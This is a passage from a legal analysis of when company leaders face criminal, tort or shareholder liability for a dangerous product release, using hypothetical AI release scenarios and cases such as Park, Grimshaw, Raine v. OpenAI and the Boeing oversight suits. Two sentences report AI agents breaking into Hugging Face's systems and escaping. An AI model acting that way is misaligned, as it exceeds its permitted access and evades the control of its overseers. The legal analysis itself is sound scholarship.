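The DeCosters' position was close to that of an AI company leader who receives a worrying evaluation result. A positive swab from a barn is evidence that the eggs may be contaminated, just as a high score on a cyberattack evaluation is evidence that a model may help someone attack a hospital. The DeCosters were at fault largely because they had such evidence and did not follow it up.

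On appeal they argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids imprisoning people who neither knew of the contamination nor personally did anything wrong. The court rejected this by two votes to one, and all three judges wrote opinions:

- Judge Diana Murphy held that the doctrine punishes officers for their own failure to prevent a violation, and that the record showed the DeCosters to be negligent. She also considered three months a relatively small penalty, and thought that a misdemeanour conviction would not gravely damage their reputations.
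- Judge Gruender agreed with the result because the DeCosters were negligent. He read *Park* as requiring proof of negligence before a court can convict an officer for a subordinate's violation.
- Judge Beam dissented. He found no precedent for prison without some measure of a guilty mind, and doubted that the two men had even been negligent. He also noted that federal egg-safety rules did not bind the company until July 2010, and that it had recalled hundreds of millions of eggs once the FDA alerted it.

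Gruender and Beam both thought that imprisoning an officer purely for someone else's violation would raise serious constitutional problems. A prosecutor who wants a prison sentence would therefore be wise to prove negligence, even if *Park* doesn't require it. The DeCosters asked the Supreme Court to overrule the doctrine, but it declined to hear the case.

Food prosecutions continue, but they can take years. FDA inspectors found listeria at a New Jersey cheese factory in early 2020, and its products were linked to an outbreak that killed one person and hospitalised at least 13. The company did not plead guilty until 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *From Warning Letter to Guilty Plea* (2026).

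### Why the doctrine does not reach AI models

The responsible officer doctrine determines who is guilty when a company commits a public-welfare offence. Congress or a state must first create the offence, which punishes conduct that endangers the public, such as selling contaminated food, without requiring a guilty mind. No American public-welfare offence covers general-purpose AI models. The hypothetical developer broke its own safety framework, but crossing a threshold set by a company is not in itself a crime.

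In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) finds no offence that squarely fits the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and proposes a new one, failure to prevent harm, which would apply to companies. For individuals, the responsible corporate officer doctrine currently reaches AI mainly through products that the FDA already regulates. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects prosecutors to try to use it against executives whose companies use AI in that field. That might put the head of a company selling diagnostic software at risk of prosecution, but generally not the head of one selling a chatbot.

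If Congress made it a misdemeanour to release, without adequate safeguards, a model that had crossed a danger threshold, and courts applied the *Park* test, Variant A would be an easy case. The chief executive had the power to delay the release and overruled the people asking for a delay. The chief executive's honest disbelief in the safety test, which was the best defence to recklessness, would matter much less.

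In variant B, the chief executive never saw the report but could have refused to release anything without one. On the strict reading of *Park*, this is probably enough to convict. On Gruender's reading, the prosecutor must show that a careful chief executive would have noticed that the cyber result was missing. That seems fairly easy to show if the framework requires results to go to the chief executive before every release. It would be much harder if a trusted manager had reported that the model passed, unless the same manager had been caught hiding results before. The manager also risks conviction, since *Park* allows more than one person to be responsible for a violation.

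Variant C is worse for the chief executive than variant B, because the order not to put results in writing is itself a failure to set up a way to prevent the violation. The prosecutor would not have to prove what the chief executive suspected when giving the order. Even variant D does not guarantee protection, since Park and the DeCosters lost their cases after responding to warnings with fixes that proved inadequate.

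### California's duty to report a concealed danger

California takes a narrower approach and punishes managers for keeping quiet. Section 387 of its Penal Code, from the Corporate Criminal Liability Act of 1989, is nicknamed the "Be a Manager, Go to Jail" Act, according to the law firm Seyfarth's guide for employers, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

The text on FindLaw, current to January 2025, applies to a manager with "actual knowledge" of a "serious concealed danger" associated with a product or business practice. The manager has 15 days to inform the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, in writing and to warn affected employees, but must do both immediately if there is an imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. A manager who knowingly fails to do so can get up to a year in county jail and a fine of up to $10,000, or in more serious cases up to three years in custody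 and a fine of up to $25,000. The maximum fine for a company is $1 million. The duty normally lapses if the company removes the danger before the deadline.

A manager has "actual knowledge" of a danger if they have information that would convince a reasonable person in their situation that the danger exists, even if they don't believe it themselves. A chief executive who read the report and sincerely thought it was nonsense could therefore have actual knowledge. The prosecutor still has to prove that the information reached the manager, not just that a reasonable manager would have had it.

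An AI model would probably count as a product. The definition includes intangible goods and services, which seems to cover both a downloadable model and one that customers use over the internet. But the danger must fall under the authority of one of twelve listed agencies, including the FDA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. None of them regulates general-purpose AI. A danger from a model built into a car or a medical device might qualify because of where the model is used, but a general cyber danger probably would not.

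A prosecutor would also have to show that foreseeable use of the model creates a "substantial probability" of death or great bodily harm. In the hypothetical test, the model got into 30% of simulated networks, which is far from enough to prove that.

If the legislature added an AI regulator to the list and the danger were serious enough, the chief executive in variant A would commit the offence by staying silent past the deadline, but not by releasing the model. If the risk was not imminent, they could release it on day 3, report the danger on day 15 and still comply with section 387. Compliance would not necessarily warn the hospital, because the written warning is for the developer's own exposed staff and it would be up to the agencies to tell anyone else. Cal/OSHA's manual for handling these reports, *Corporate Criminal Liability Act* (1991), requires staff to refer a danger outside Cal/OSHA's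 remit to the appropriate agency by telephone within 24 hours.

The chief executive in variant B would have a good defence, because they never had the information. The manager who stopped the report did have it, and could be prosecuted if they had real authority over the product's safety or its testing. In variant C, the chief executive might escape liability for the same reason. The definition doesn't cover people who arrange not to receive information, so a prosecutor would look for a conversation in which somebody told the chief executive the result.

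Prosecutors cannot use a report made under section 387 against any manager in a criminal case, except one for perjury or making a false statement. This gives managers one less reason to stay silent, though a prosecutor could presumably still use the original test report.

Recorded prosecutions seem to be rare. In August 2025 the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office announced charges against a sterilisation company, its president and its manager over workers' alleged exposure to a gas linked to cancer (*Felony Charges Filed Against Parter Medical Products Inc. and Owners*, 2025). Both men faced a count of failing to disclose a serious concealed danger, along with counts of forgery, filing a false document and mishandling hazardous waste. These were allegations, but as in the peanut case, prosecutors combined charges about the danger with charges about false paperwork.

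In a similar federal case involving consumer goods, a jury convicted two executives of failing to report defective dehumidifiers linked to multiple fires. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Found Guilty in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution* describes the case as the first of its kind under the Consumer Product Safety Act, which Congress passed in 1972.

### Consent, connivance and neglect in Britain

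British law imposes a broader duty. Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires employers to run their businesses so that, as far as reasonably practicable, they do not expose people they don't employ to risks to their health or safety, and section 33 makes it a crime to breach that duty. The duty isn't limited to particular products such as food or drugs, so a prosecutor could at least argue that it covers the release of a dangerous AI model. This would be a new use of a law that inspectors mostly apply to physical hazards, and it probably wouldn't reach a developer that does all its work in California.

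When a company commits such an offence, section 37 of the Act also makes a director, manager or similar officer guilty if it happened with their "consent or connivance" or was attributable to their neglect. *Section 37*, by the safety consultancy LRB Consulting, explains that consent and connivance imply both knowledge and a decision based on that knowledge. Neglect does not require knowledge, but the prosecution must connect the company's offence to something the individual failed to do, so holding a senior post isn't enough.

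Courts can fine or imprison convicted leaders, and can also disqualify them from running companies. In practice, the penalty can be small. The British Safety Council's *Directors in the dock* describes a nursery manager responsible for overseeing health and safety. A court found a toddler's death attributable to her neglect and fined her £2,000 in 2022.

Variant A fits consent well, assuming the company itself committed an offence, because the chief executive knew the test result and decided on the release. In variant B the prosecution would have to prove neglect, perhaps by showing that the chief executive had ignored earlier gaps in reporting or had never asked for the result. The law firm Brabners' *ICO & Ofcom investigations into Grok* warns that section 37 liability can be hard to prove against a director who lacked direct knowledge or control. A careful chief executive would have a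 strong defence if a manager had deliberately hidden a report from them.

The British rule is clearest on variant C. *Legal responsibilities of employers*, guidance from the workplace safety regulator HSE, explains that directors cannot avoid a charge of neglect by arranging the business so that they stay ignorant of circumstances that would oblige them to act. A British prosecutor could argue that the arrangement itself was the neglect, whereas an American prosecutor using wilful blindness would have to prove that the chief executive already thought a bad result highly probable.

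Because two patients died, a British prosecutor might also consider gross negligence manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The prosecutor would have to prove that the leader's own grossly negligent conduct caused the deaths, so the problem of causation would arise again.

### Punishing people who did not know

Justice Frank Murphy made the classic objection to these laws in his dissent in *Dotterweich*. He called it a fundamental principle that guilt is personal, and thought it wrong to convict someone who had no evil intention and did not know about the crime. Such a person might owe the company's shareholders damages for mismanagement, but a conviction carries a stigma that damages do not. In their petition to the Supreme Court, which FDA Law Blog published, the DeCosters added that the doctrine criminalises a broad range of innocent conduct, invites arbitrary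 enforcement and fails to give fair warning of what is forbidden.

The usual reply is that people choose to run food companies. In *Park*, the Court said the doctrine demands no more than the public may expect of people who "voluntarily assume positions of authority" in businesses that affect its health. Those people also control the safeguards, while customers can't inspect the warehouse. A hospital patient is in an even weaker position, having never chosen to deal with the AI company. A rule that requires knowledge may also let everyone at the top of a large organisation escape liability, because information is spread thinly across it. This seems especially likely with AI because, as Just Security points out, the unpredictability of generative models arguably shields their developers from liability for crimes that require knowing or wilful conduct.

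The reply works well against the complaint that leaders are taken by surprise, but it doesn't justify convicting someone who did everything a careful person could. People who take a job accept its duties, but it is a stretch to say they also accept guilt for harm that no reasonable effort would have prevented. Requiring negligence, as Gruender did, removes most of this difficulty, though people still disagree about whether carelessness alone should ever send someone to prison. Judge Beam's point about the egg-safety rules also has some force for AI, since a court can't easily say what a careful chief executive would do about a score of 6 out of 20 when the industry has no settled answer. The company's own framework gives a partial answer, at least if its leaders approved it.

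Fairness also trades off against deterrence. Courts tolerate weak proof of fault partly because the penalties are small. But a $250 fine would not delay the release of a model worth billions, though a short prison term or the loss of a career might. A legislature that wanted to threaten AI executives with many years in prison would have to require proof of considerably more fault, closer to recklessness.

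The complaint about fair warning is easier to address. The Court in *Dotterweich* would not say who was responsible, but an AI law could require each company to name the people who decide on a release. Britain's regime for senior bankers already works similarly. At Anthropic, those people would include the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a *Park*-style law would expose the Responsible Scaling Officer to prosecution for approving a release too easily.

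## Lawsuits by injured people against leaders personally

The families of the two patients in the running example can sue in tort without waiting for a prosecutor to act or for Congress to create an offence, and they can name the chief executive as a defendant alongside the company. Suing only the company is usually simpler, since it has more money and is generally liable for what its employees do at work. To win against the chief executive as well, the families have to prove what that person did.

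### Taking part in the wrong

Under American law, officers are liable for torts that they took part in, directed or authorised, even if they were acting for the company. They are not liable for a company's torts merely because they hold office.

The California Supreme Court applied this rule to the directors of a condominium association in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). A resident worried about crime had put up her own outdoor lights, and the board ordered her to remove them. An intruder attacked her after she switched them off. The court let her sue the directors for negligence. A plaintiff must show either that a director specifically ordered or joined in the harmful act, or that the director knew or should have known of a hazard under their control and carelessly failed to deal with it. The plaintiff must also show that a sensible person who knew what the director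 knew would have acted differently.

In variant A, where the chief executive read the report and overruled it, the families could meet this test fairly easily. Honest disbelief in the evaluation is a good defence to recklessness, but here it would help only if it was reasonable. In variant B, where a manager stopped the report, the chief executive still took part in the release by ordering it. The families would have to show that a careful chief executive would have asked for the missing cyber result.

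Causation is easier to prove than in a manslaughter case, because the families need to show only that the eight-week delay would more likely than not have prevented the attack. They may also be better able to respond if the defence blames a customer who deliberately attacked the hospital. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to let a third party's misuse relieve the defendant of liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. A report that the model can break into company networks makes a break-in at a hospital fairly foreseeable. But some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such suits would harm society, and a court could do the same for AI developers.

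### Why the claims against Zuckerberg failed

Plaintiffs in 25 lawsuits tried to hold Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally liable for the effects of Facebook and Instagram on children. They said he had ignored repeated internal warnings and publicly played down the risks, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed the personal claims in April 2024 but let the plaintiffs try again. According to the law professor Goldman in *Zuckerberg Avoids Personal Liability for Social Media “Addiction”*, one difficulty was that in several states a person is liable for staying silent only if they had a duty to speak, and Zuckerberg owed the plaintiffs no such duty because he had never dealt with them personally.

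The plaintiffs tried again using the participation rule and lost again in November 2024. Their new complaint alleged that Zuckerberg controlled the design of the products, knew about the risks and refused resources for child safety. It also included what looked like a clear example of a leader overruling a safety decision. According to Courthouse News' *Zuckerberg scores win in sprawling case over addictive nature of Facebook, Instagram*, the plaintiffs said he stepped in to stop a ban on camera filters that imitate plastic surgery, although almost two dozen experts supported it.

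The claims against Zuckerberg personally failed because they were about concealment and misrepresentation. The plaintiffs had to show that he took part in hiding information, and a chief executive does not hide anything merely by rejecting a safety proposal. ZwillGen's *FTC Take Note* (2024), a law firm's analysis, quotes the judge's concern that liability based on control would "dissolve the distinction between a chief executive and the corporation". The judge accepted that discovery, when each side must hand over documents, might show that he was more actively involved. The claims against Meta continued.

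The ruling is less of an obstacle to the hospital families than it may appear. If they sue over a negligent release, the wrong is the chief executive's own decision to overrule the safety team. For a concealment claim, they need evidence that the chief executive told someone to hide the result.

Their complaint would still have to be specific. It should identify the release decision, allege that the chief executive made it, describe the warning and when the chief executive received it, and explain how heeding it would have saved the patients. Outsiders rarely know these things when they sue, so they may need a leak or documents from suing the company first.

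### Punitive damages and the Ford Pinto

If a leader ignored a warning, the company may also have to pay much more. Ordinary damages compensate the victim, but section 3294 of California's Civil Code also allows punitive damages, meant to punish the defendant, if the plaintiff proves "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence. That standard is higher than the ordinary civil one but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Malice includes despicable conduct carried on with a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others", so the plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone meant to cause harm. This kind of malice is close to criminal recklessness, but the injured person can bring the case instead of a prosecutor.

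A company can be made to pay punitive damages over an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent acted with malice, authorised or ratified the conduct, or knowingly employed someone unfit. The California Supreme Court defines a managing agent as an employee with substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine company policy. A safety tester's knowledge of a danger therefore doesn't expose the company to punitive damages, but the company may be exposed if its chief executive hears about the danger from the tester and goes ahead anyway.

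The classic example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, which a California appeals court decided in 1981. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway, and it caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. Ford's crash tests had shown that a rear impact at about 21 miles per hour could puncture the fuel tank, and engineers had identified fixes costing a few dollars per car.

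The plaintiffs had to connect those tests to Ford's management. Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash-testing programme, testified that the highest level of management had approved production knowing about the weak tank and the cheap fixes. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award, finding enough evidence that management had gone ahead with production to save money, despite the test results.

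*Grimshaw* fits variant A well, with the evaluation report in place of the crash tests. But the award was against Ford, and no executive had to pay it. California later tightened the statute, adding the words "willful" and "despicable" and the higher standard of proof in 1987. An estimate of the cost of waiting eight weeks, written by someone who never mentioned the risk to other people, would help the families meet these stricter requirements.

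The hospital families may also have trouble getting punitive damages, because both patients died. Gray's family could not get them for her death, though Grimshaw could for his injuries. California generally allows them only through the claim the dead person could have brought, so it matters whether each patient survived the network failure for a while before dying. An exception applies where the defendant has been convicted of a felony for the killing, so a manslaughter conviction could also make punitive damages available.

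In variant B, the company's exposure depends on the manager who stopped the report. If that manager sets release policy, they may be a managing agent, and the company may have to pay. If they are more junior, the company has a good argument that nobody senior enough knew. In variant D, as in a criminal case, much depends on whether the chief executive knew that nobody had checked the fix.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube and had acted with malice. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google. The judge has the final say on the amount, according to CPR News' *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). One award of this size is trivial for such companies,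 but thousands of people have brought similar claims.

### Raine v. OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known AI suit against a leader personally. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and gave him technical guidance.

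The case against Altman rests largely on the release of the model GPT-4o in May 2024. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family, the Raines allege that:

- Altman learned that Google would unveil a new model on 14 May, and moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May.
- To meet that date, OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.
- Safety staff asked for more time to look for ways the model could cause harm, and Altman "personally overruled them".

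If the Raines can prove this, they would probably satisfy the participation rule, because they blame Altman for a decision rather than his position. They also seek punitive damages under section 3294, alleging "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users. Ten defendants are unnamed employees, so the family can add others who approved the release once it identifies them.

Causation may be the weak point. As the Raines describe it, the safety staff asked for more time, which is less damning than a test result showing that the model would harm suicidal teenagers. Adam died eleven months after the launch, and by then OpenAI had revised the model's instructions on self-harm. The family blames those changes too, so Altman's lawyers could argue that his launch date had little to do with the death.

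The Raines have some evidence that a longer evaluation would have caught the problem. They say OpenAI appears to have tested GPT-4o with single questions, on which it scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested the same model in longer conversations, it scored 73.5%. If staff would have run the longer tests given a few more weeks, that would suggest the rushed schedule was a cause. But the family would still have to show that OpenAI would have fixed what it found.

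OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It denies causing Adam's death, and in its November 2025 answer to the suit it blamed misuse of ChatGPT.

In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with about a dozen others. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) describes them as suits against both OpenAI and Altman. The claim about overruled safety staff also appears in other complaints, including Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that lawyers filed four more private suits in October and expected them to join the same proceeding. No court seems to have decided yet whether Altman took part in a tort.

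### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after killing two relatives at home. Eight victims and the attacker died. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, and the company had closed it without telling the police.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. Thirty more people who had been at the school filed suits on 2 September, as Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations to be a credible threat and recommended alerting the Canadian police, and that managers overruled them. The newer complaints allege that the company's public relations side, under its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, made the decision to overrule the investigators,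 and that Altman ratified it. Lehane isn't a defendant.

OpenAI accepts that it considered alerting the police and did not, and Altman has apologised for this. It also accepts that the attacker opened a second account, which it says it found only after the shooting. It denies that Lehane was involved or that public relations played any part. OpenAI says it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a report, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada Shooting Victims*. All the suits were at an early stage when the September complaints were filed.

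The warning here was about a user rather than a model, but as in variant A, staff thought the danger was serious enough to act on and the people above them disagreed. An honest belief that there was no imminent threat would again be a defence to a claim of conscious disregard, but not necessarily to one of negligence.

The plaintiffs make their central allegation about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but have no first-hand knowledge. The claim against Altman personally depends heavily on whether he knew of the recommendation. The company's exposure to punitive damages depends less on him, since it would be enough that any officer or managing agent consciously disregarded the danger. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says the investigators and the legal department report to him, though this doesn't show that he made the decision.

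The plaintiffs also have to show that OpenAI had a duty to call the police. American tort law usually doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists whose patients threaten a particular person, because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. It is an open question whether a chatbot company has such a relationship with its users. The families in the hospital example would find it easier to show a duty, because releasing a model is an act rather than a failure to act.

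### Settlements and suits that name only companies

Courts might have answered some of these questions in the suits against the founders of Character.AI, a company that makes chatbots with invented personalities. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, sued the company, Google and the two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She alleged that the founders left Google because it refused, partly for safety reasons, to release a similar chatbot, and that they then launched one themselves. If this is true, they had heard the safety warnings before they started the company.

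In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The founders had also argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them personally. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The Raines avoided the jurisdiction obstacle by suing Altman in California, where he lives.

Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the founders knew the product was dangerous, whether launching it amounted to taking part in a tort, or whether it caused the boy's death. A settlement is not an admission of liability and sets no precedent for later cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, which slows the development of the law. Companies also have a reason to settle claims against their leaders, who would otherwise have to testify in public about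 what they knew. Meta's leaders, for instance, settled a derivative suit in 2025 after the trial had started.

A settlement leaves it unclear whether the leader paid anything, because companies commonly agree to cover their officers' legal costs and damages, and buy insurance to do so. Punitive damages are a partial exception, because California doesn't let insurers pay them. Such an award would hurt a chief executive who had to pay it personally far more than it would hurt the company, but it requires a verdict.

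In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop them from developing more advanced models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes several of the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI but names none of them as a defendant. The nonprofits want a court order rather than money, and such an order can bind the companies without a finding that any leader was at fault. California's attorney general also named only OpenAI entities when suing over the Hugging Face attack, although the state says the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Florida, however, sued Altman as well as OpenAI in June, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT as safe without warning users of its dangers.

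## The duty of oversight in Delaware corporate law

The law of the state where a company is incorporated normally governs derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. About two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), and so are Anthropic and OpenAI.

The usual claim is that the leaders breached the duty of oversight, which requires them to try in good faith to set up a reporting system, monitor it and respond to what they learn from it. Lawyers also call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about the health care company Caremark, which had paid about $250 million to resolve charges that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders blamed the directors for not stopping it. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors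 paid nothing, and he called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes this remark as still accurate.

### Two ways to fail

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), after a bank called AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff had not reported suspicious transactions. The court said directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system for getting information to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for instance by ignoring red flags. Red flags are warnings so clear that a leader who knowingly ignores them acts in bad faith. The AmSouth directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting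 system and the shareholders could not point to a red flag that the board had seen.

Both kinds of claim require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Directors who honestly try are not liable for running a poor system or misreading what it reports. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that neither a disaster nor a failed reporting system is enough by itself. Directors rarely write down that they are neglecting their duties, so a court has to infer bad faith from something extreme, such as having no system at all for monitoring the company's most important risk.

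Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, seemed to have that gap. In 2015 a listeria outbreak from its products killed three people, and the company recalled all of them. Blue Bell had its own testing programme, an outside laboratory and a food safety auditor, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. The board met monthly and regularly heard from the chief executive and the head of operations. But the minutes had no detail on food safety, and the directors did not know about the red flags before the outbreak. They had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to bring them bad results.

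The Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate cases, dismissed the shareholder's suit, but the state's Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The Supreme Court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, and that a board that let managers decide what it heard about food safety might not have made a good-faith effort to oversee it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed federal food rules, but the court replied that this did not show the board itself was monitoring food safety.

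*Marchand* allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether the directors had acted in bad faith. The Court of Chancery took up that question in February 2026, when it began its first full trial of an oversight claim. Blue Bell's vice president of operations testified that the company found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time, Paul Kruse, stopped further testing and sold the products (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026)). Kruse told the court that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports (Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026)).

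At closing arguments on 28 July, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook asked whether a system built on "loose, unwritten expectations" about what managers should report could satisfy the duty. The defence replied that food safety information did reach the board. It also argued that even if the shareholders prove an utter failure of oversight, they must separately prove that the directors knew they were failing. If Cook agrees, a board with no system could still win because its members never realised they needed one. In August, Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Victory, Blue Bell Trial Shape Board Oversight Duties* (2026) said a ruling might come later in the year.

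### Disregarding a risk and disregarding a duty

Delaware law treats conscious disregard of a risk very differently from conscious disregard of a duty. Zurn explains the difference in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), a case about Boeing's directors. She writes that gross negligence has a special meaning in Delaware corporate law and requires "conduct akin to recklessness". Her footnote 149 quotes the state's statutory definition of recklessness, which is almost the same as the Model Penal Code's.

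A director who is reckless in this way breaches the duty of care, but an oversight claim requires bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty.

Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies' charters do so. But no charter can excuse disloyalty or bad faith. Suppose the invented developer's whole board had read the cyber report, understood that the model might cripple a hospital, and approved the release because the directors thought the revenue was worth the risk. Under such a charter, the shareholders might prove gross negligence and still collect nothing from the directors.

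That result seems perverse, since a director who knowingly risks other people's lives is safer from liability than one who never attends meetings. It makes more sense as a rule about the company's money. Shareholders can spread their risk by owning many companies, so they may prefer directors willing to take some chances. But this reasoning doesn't extend to the hospital's patients, who never bought shares and have to rely on criminal and tort law.

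Chief executives have less protection than directors. Since 2022, Delaware has let a company's charter excuse senior officers from damages for breaching their duty of care in suits that shareholders bring for themselves, but not in claims by the company or derivative claims on its behalf. So in variant A, where the chief executive read the report and overruled it, the chief executive could owe the company damages for gross negligence without proof of bad faith. Also being a director would not help the chief executive much, because the charter's protection for directors covers only what they do as directors, and ordering a release is normally an officer's job.

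The claim would still be difficult to win. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that leaders made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it was best for the company. Shareholders who try to overcome that presumption by showing gross negligence usually have to attack how the leader reached the decision rather than whether it was wise. A chief executive who studied the report, listened to the safety team's argument for eight weeks and wrote down reasons for refusing might look quite careful by this measure. The chief executive in variant C, who told staff to send no written results, would look much worse.

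Variant C also comes closest to bad faith. *Stone* describes directors who consciously fail to monitor a system as "disabling themselves from being informed" of problems that need their attention, and an order to put nothing in writing could have that effect. The chief executive would presumably say the order was meant to protect trade secrets or prevent careless emails, so shareholders would need evidence that it was meant to keep bad news away.

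### The duty to report upward

For years it was unclear whether officers owed a duty of oversight. Shareholders of McDonald's sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment there and harassed employees himself. In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held in *In re McDonald's* that officers owe the duty. A chief executive's duty covers the whole company. Most other officers have to set up reporting systems only within their own area, although an especially alarming red flag elsewhere may also require them to speak up. Officers, like directors, are liable for oversight failures only if they acted in bad faith.

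An officer who sees a red flag must deal with it or report it to someone who can, such as the chief executive or the board. In variant B, the manager who stopped the report could therefore be liable if senior enough to count as an officer. The manager would have a good defence if they honestly thought the result was a testing error, but not if they knew the chief executive needed to see it and held it back to protect the launch date.

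For a chief executive, reporting upward means telling the board. In variant A, a chief executive who overrules the safety team and promptly tells the directors has met at least that duty, even if the decision was terrible. If the chief executive instead keeps the result off the board's agenda because the directors might stop the release, a court could infer that the executive knowingly failed in their duty to the company, and the business judgment rule would then no longer protect them.

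### Boeing and the door plug

Boeing's directors have faced two oversight suits before the same judge, with very different results. The first followed the crashes of two 737 MAXs in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The board at the time had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. In 2021 Morgan Zurn, then a vice chancellor, let the claims against the directors go ahead but not those against the officers, as the directors acknowledged in their *Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*. The parties then agreed to a settlement that gave Boeing $237.5 million and included a long list of reforms. Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee of the board, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

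On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet, shortly after the plane left Portland, Oregon. The plane landed safely, with minor injuries to seven passengers and a crew member. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to open the plug and repair some rivets, and had not put the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience of opening and closing door plugs. The workers did not record the removal, and nobody inspected the plug after they closed it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft, and its audit later identified 97 alleged breaches of FAA rules by Boeing and its supplier Spirit.

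Three pension funds sued 25 current and former directors and officers. Their complaint included 95 pages of alleged red flags, taken mostly from reports that management gave the board and its committees over three years. The funds argued that directors who received so many warnings about manufacturing must have ignored them in bad faith.

On 13 August 2026 Zurn, by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court but sitting in her old court, dismissed the suit. The board had discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Zurn agreed with the defence that the term "red flag" loses its meaning if it covers everything. She wrote that treating nearly every update as a red flag would risk turning Boeing's thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

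She had several reasons for rejecting the individual warnings:

- Many concerned business risk, the chance that a lawful decision turns out badly, and not legal risk, the chance that the company breaks the law. The directors knew that the workforce was inexperienced and that suppliers were sending defective parts, but neither fact meant that Boeing was acting illegally.
- Some were too vague by the time they reached the board. Annual compliance reports mentioned letters and notices from the FAA, but the plaintiffs did not show that the directors knew any of them concerned missing records of removed parts.
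- Management was already working on others. Workers had been wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and the directors heard about new training, simpler instructions and searches for the cause.
- Others had nothing to do with the accident, including tools and debris left inside aircraft and alleged retaliation against employees who certified safety.

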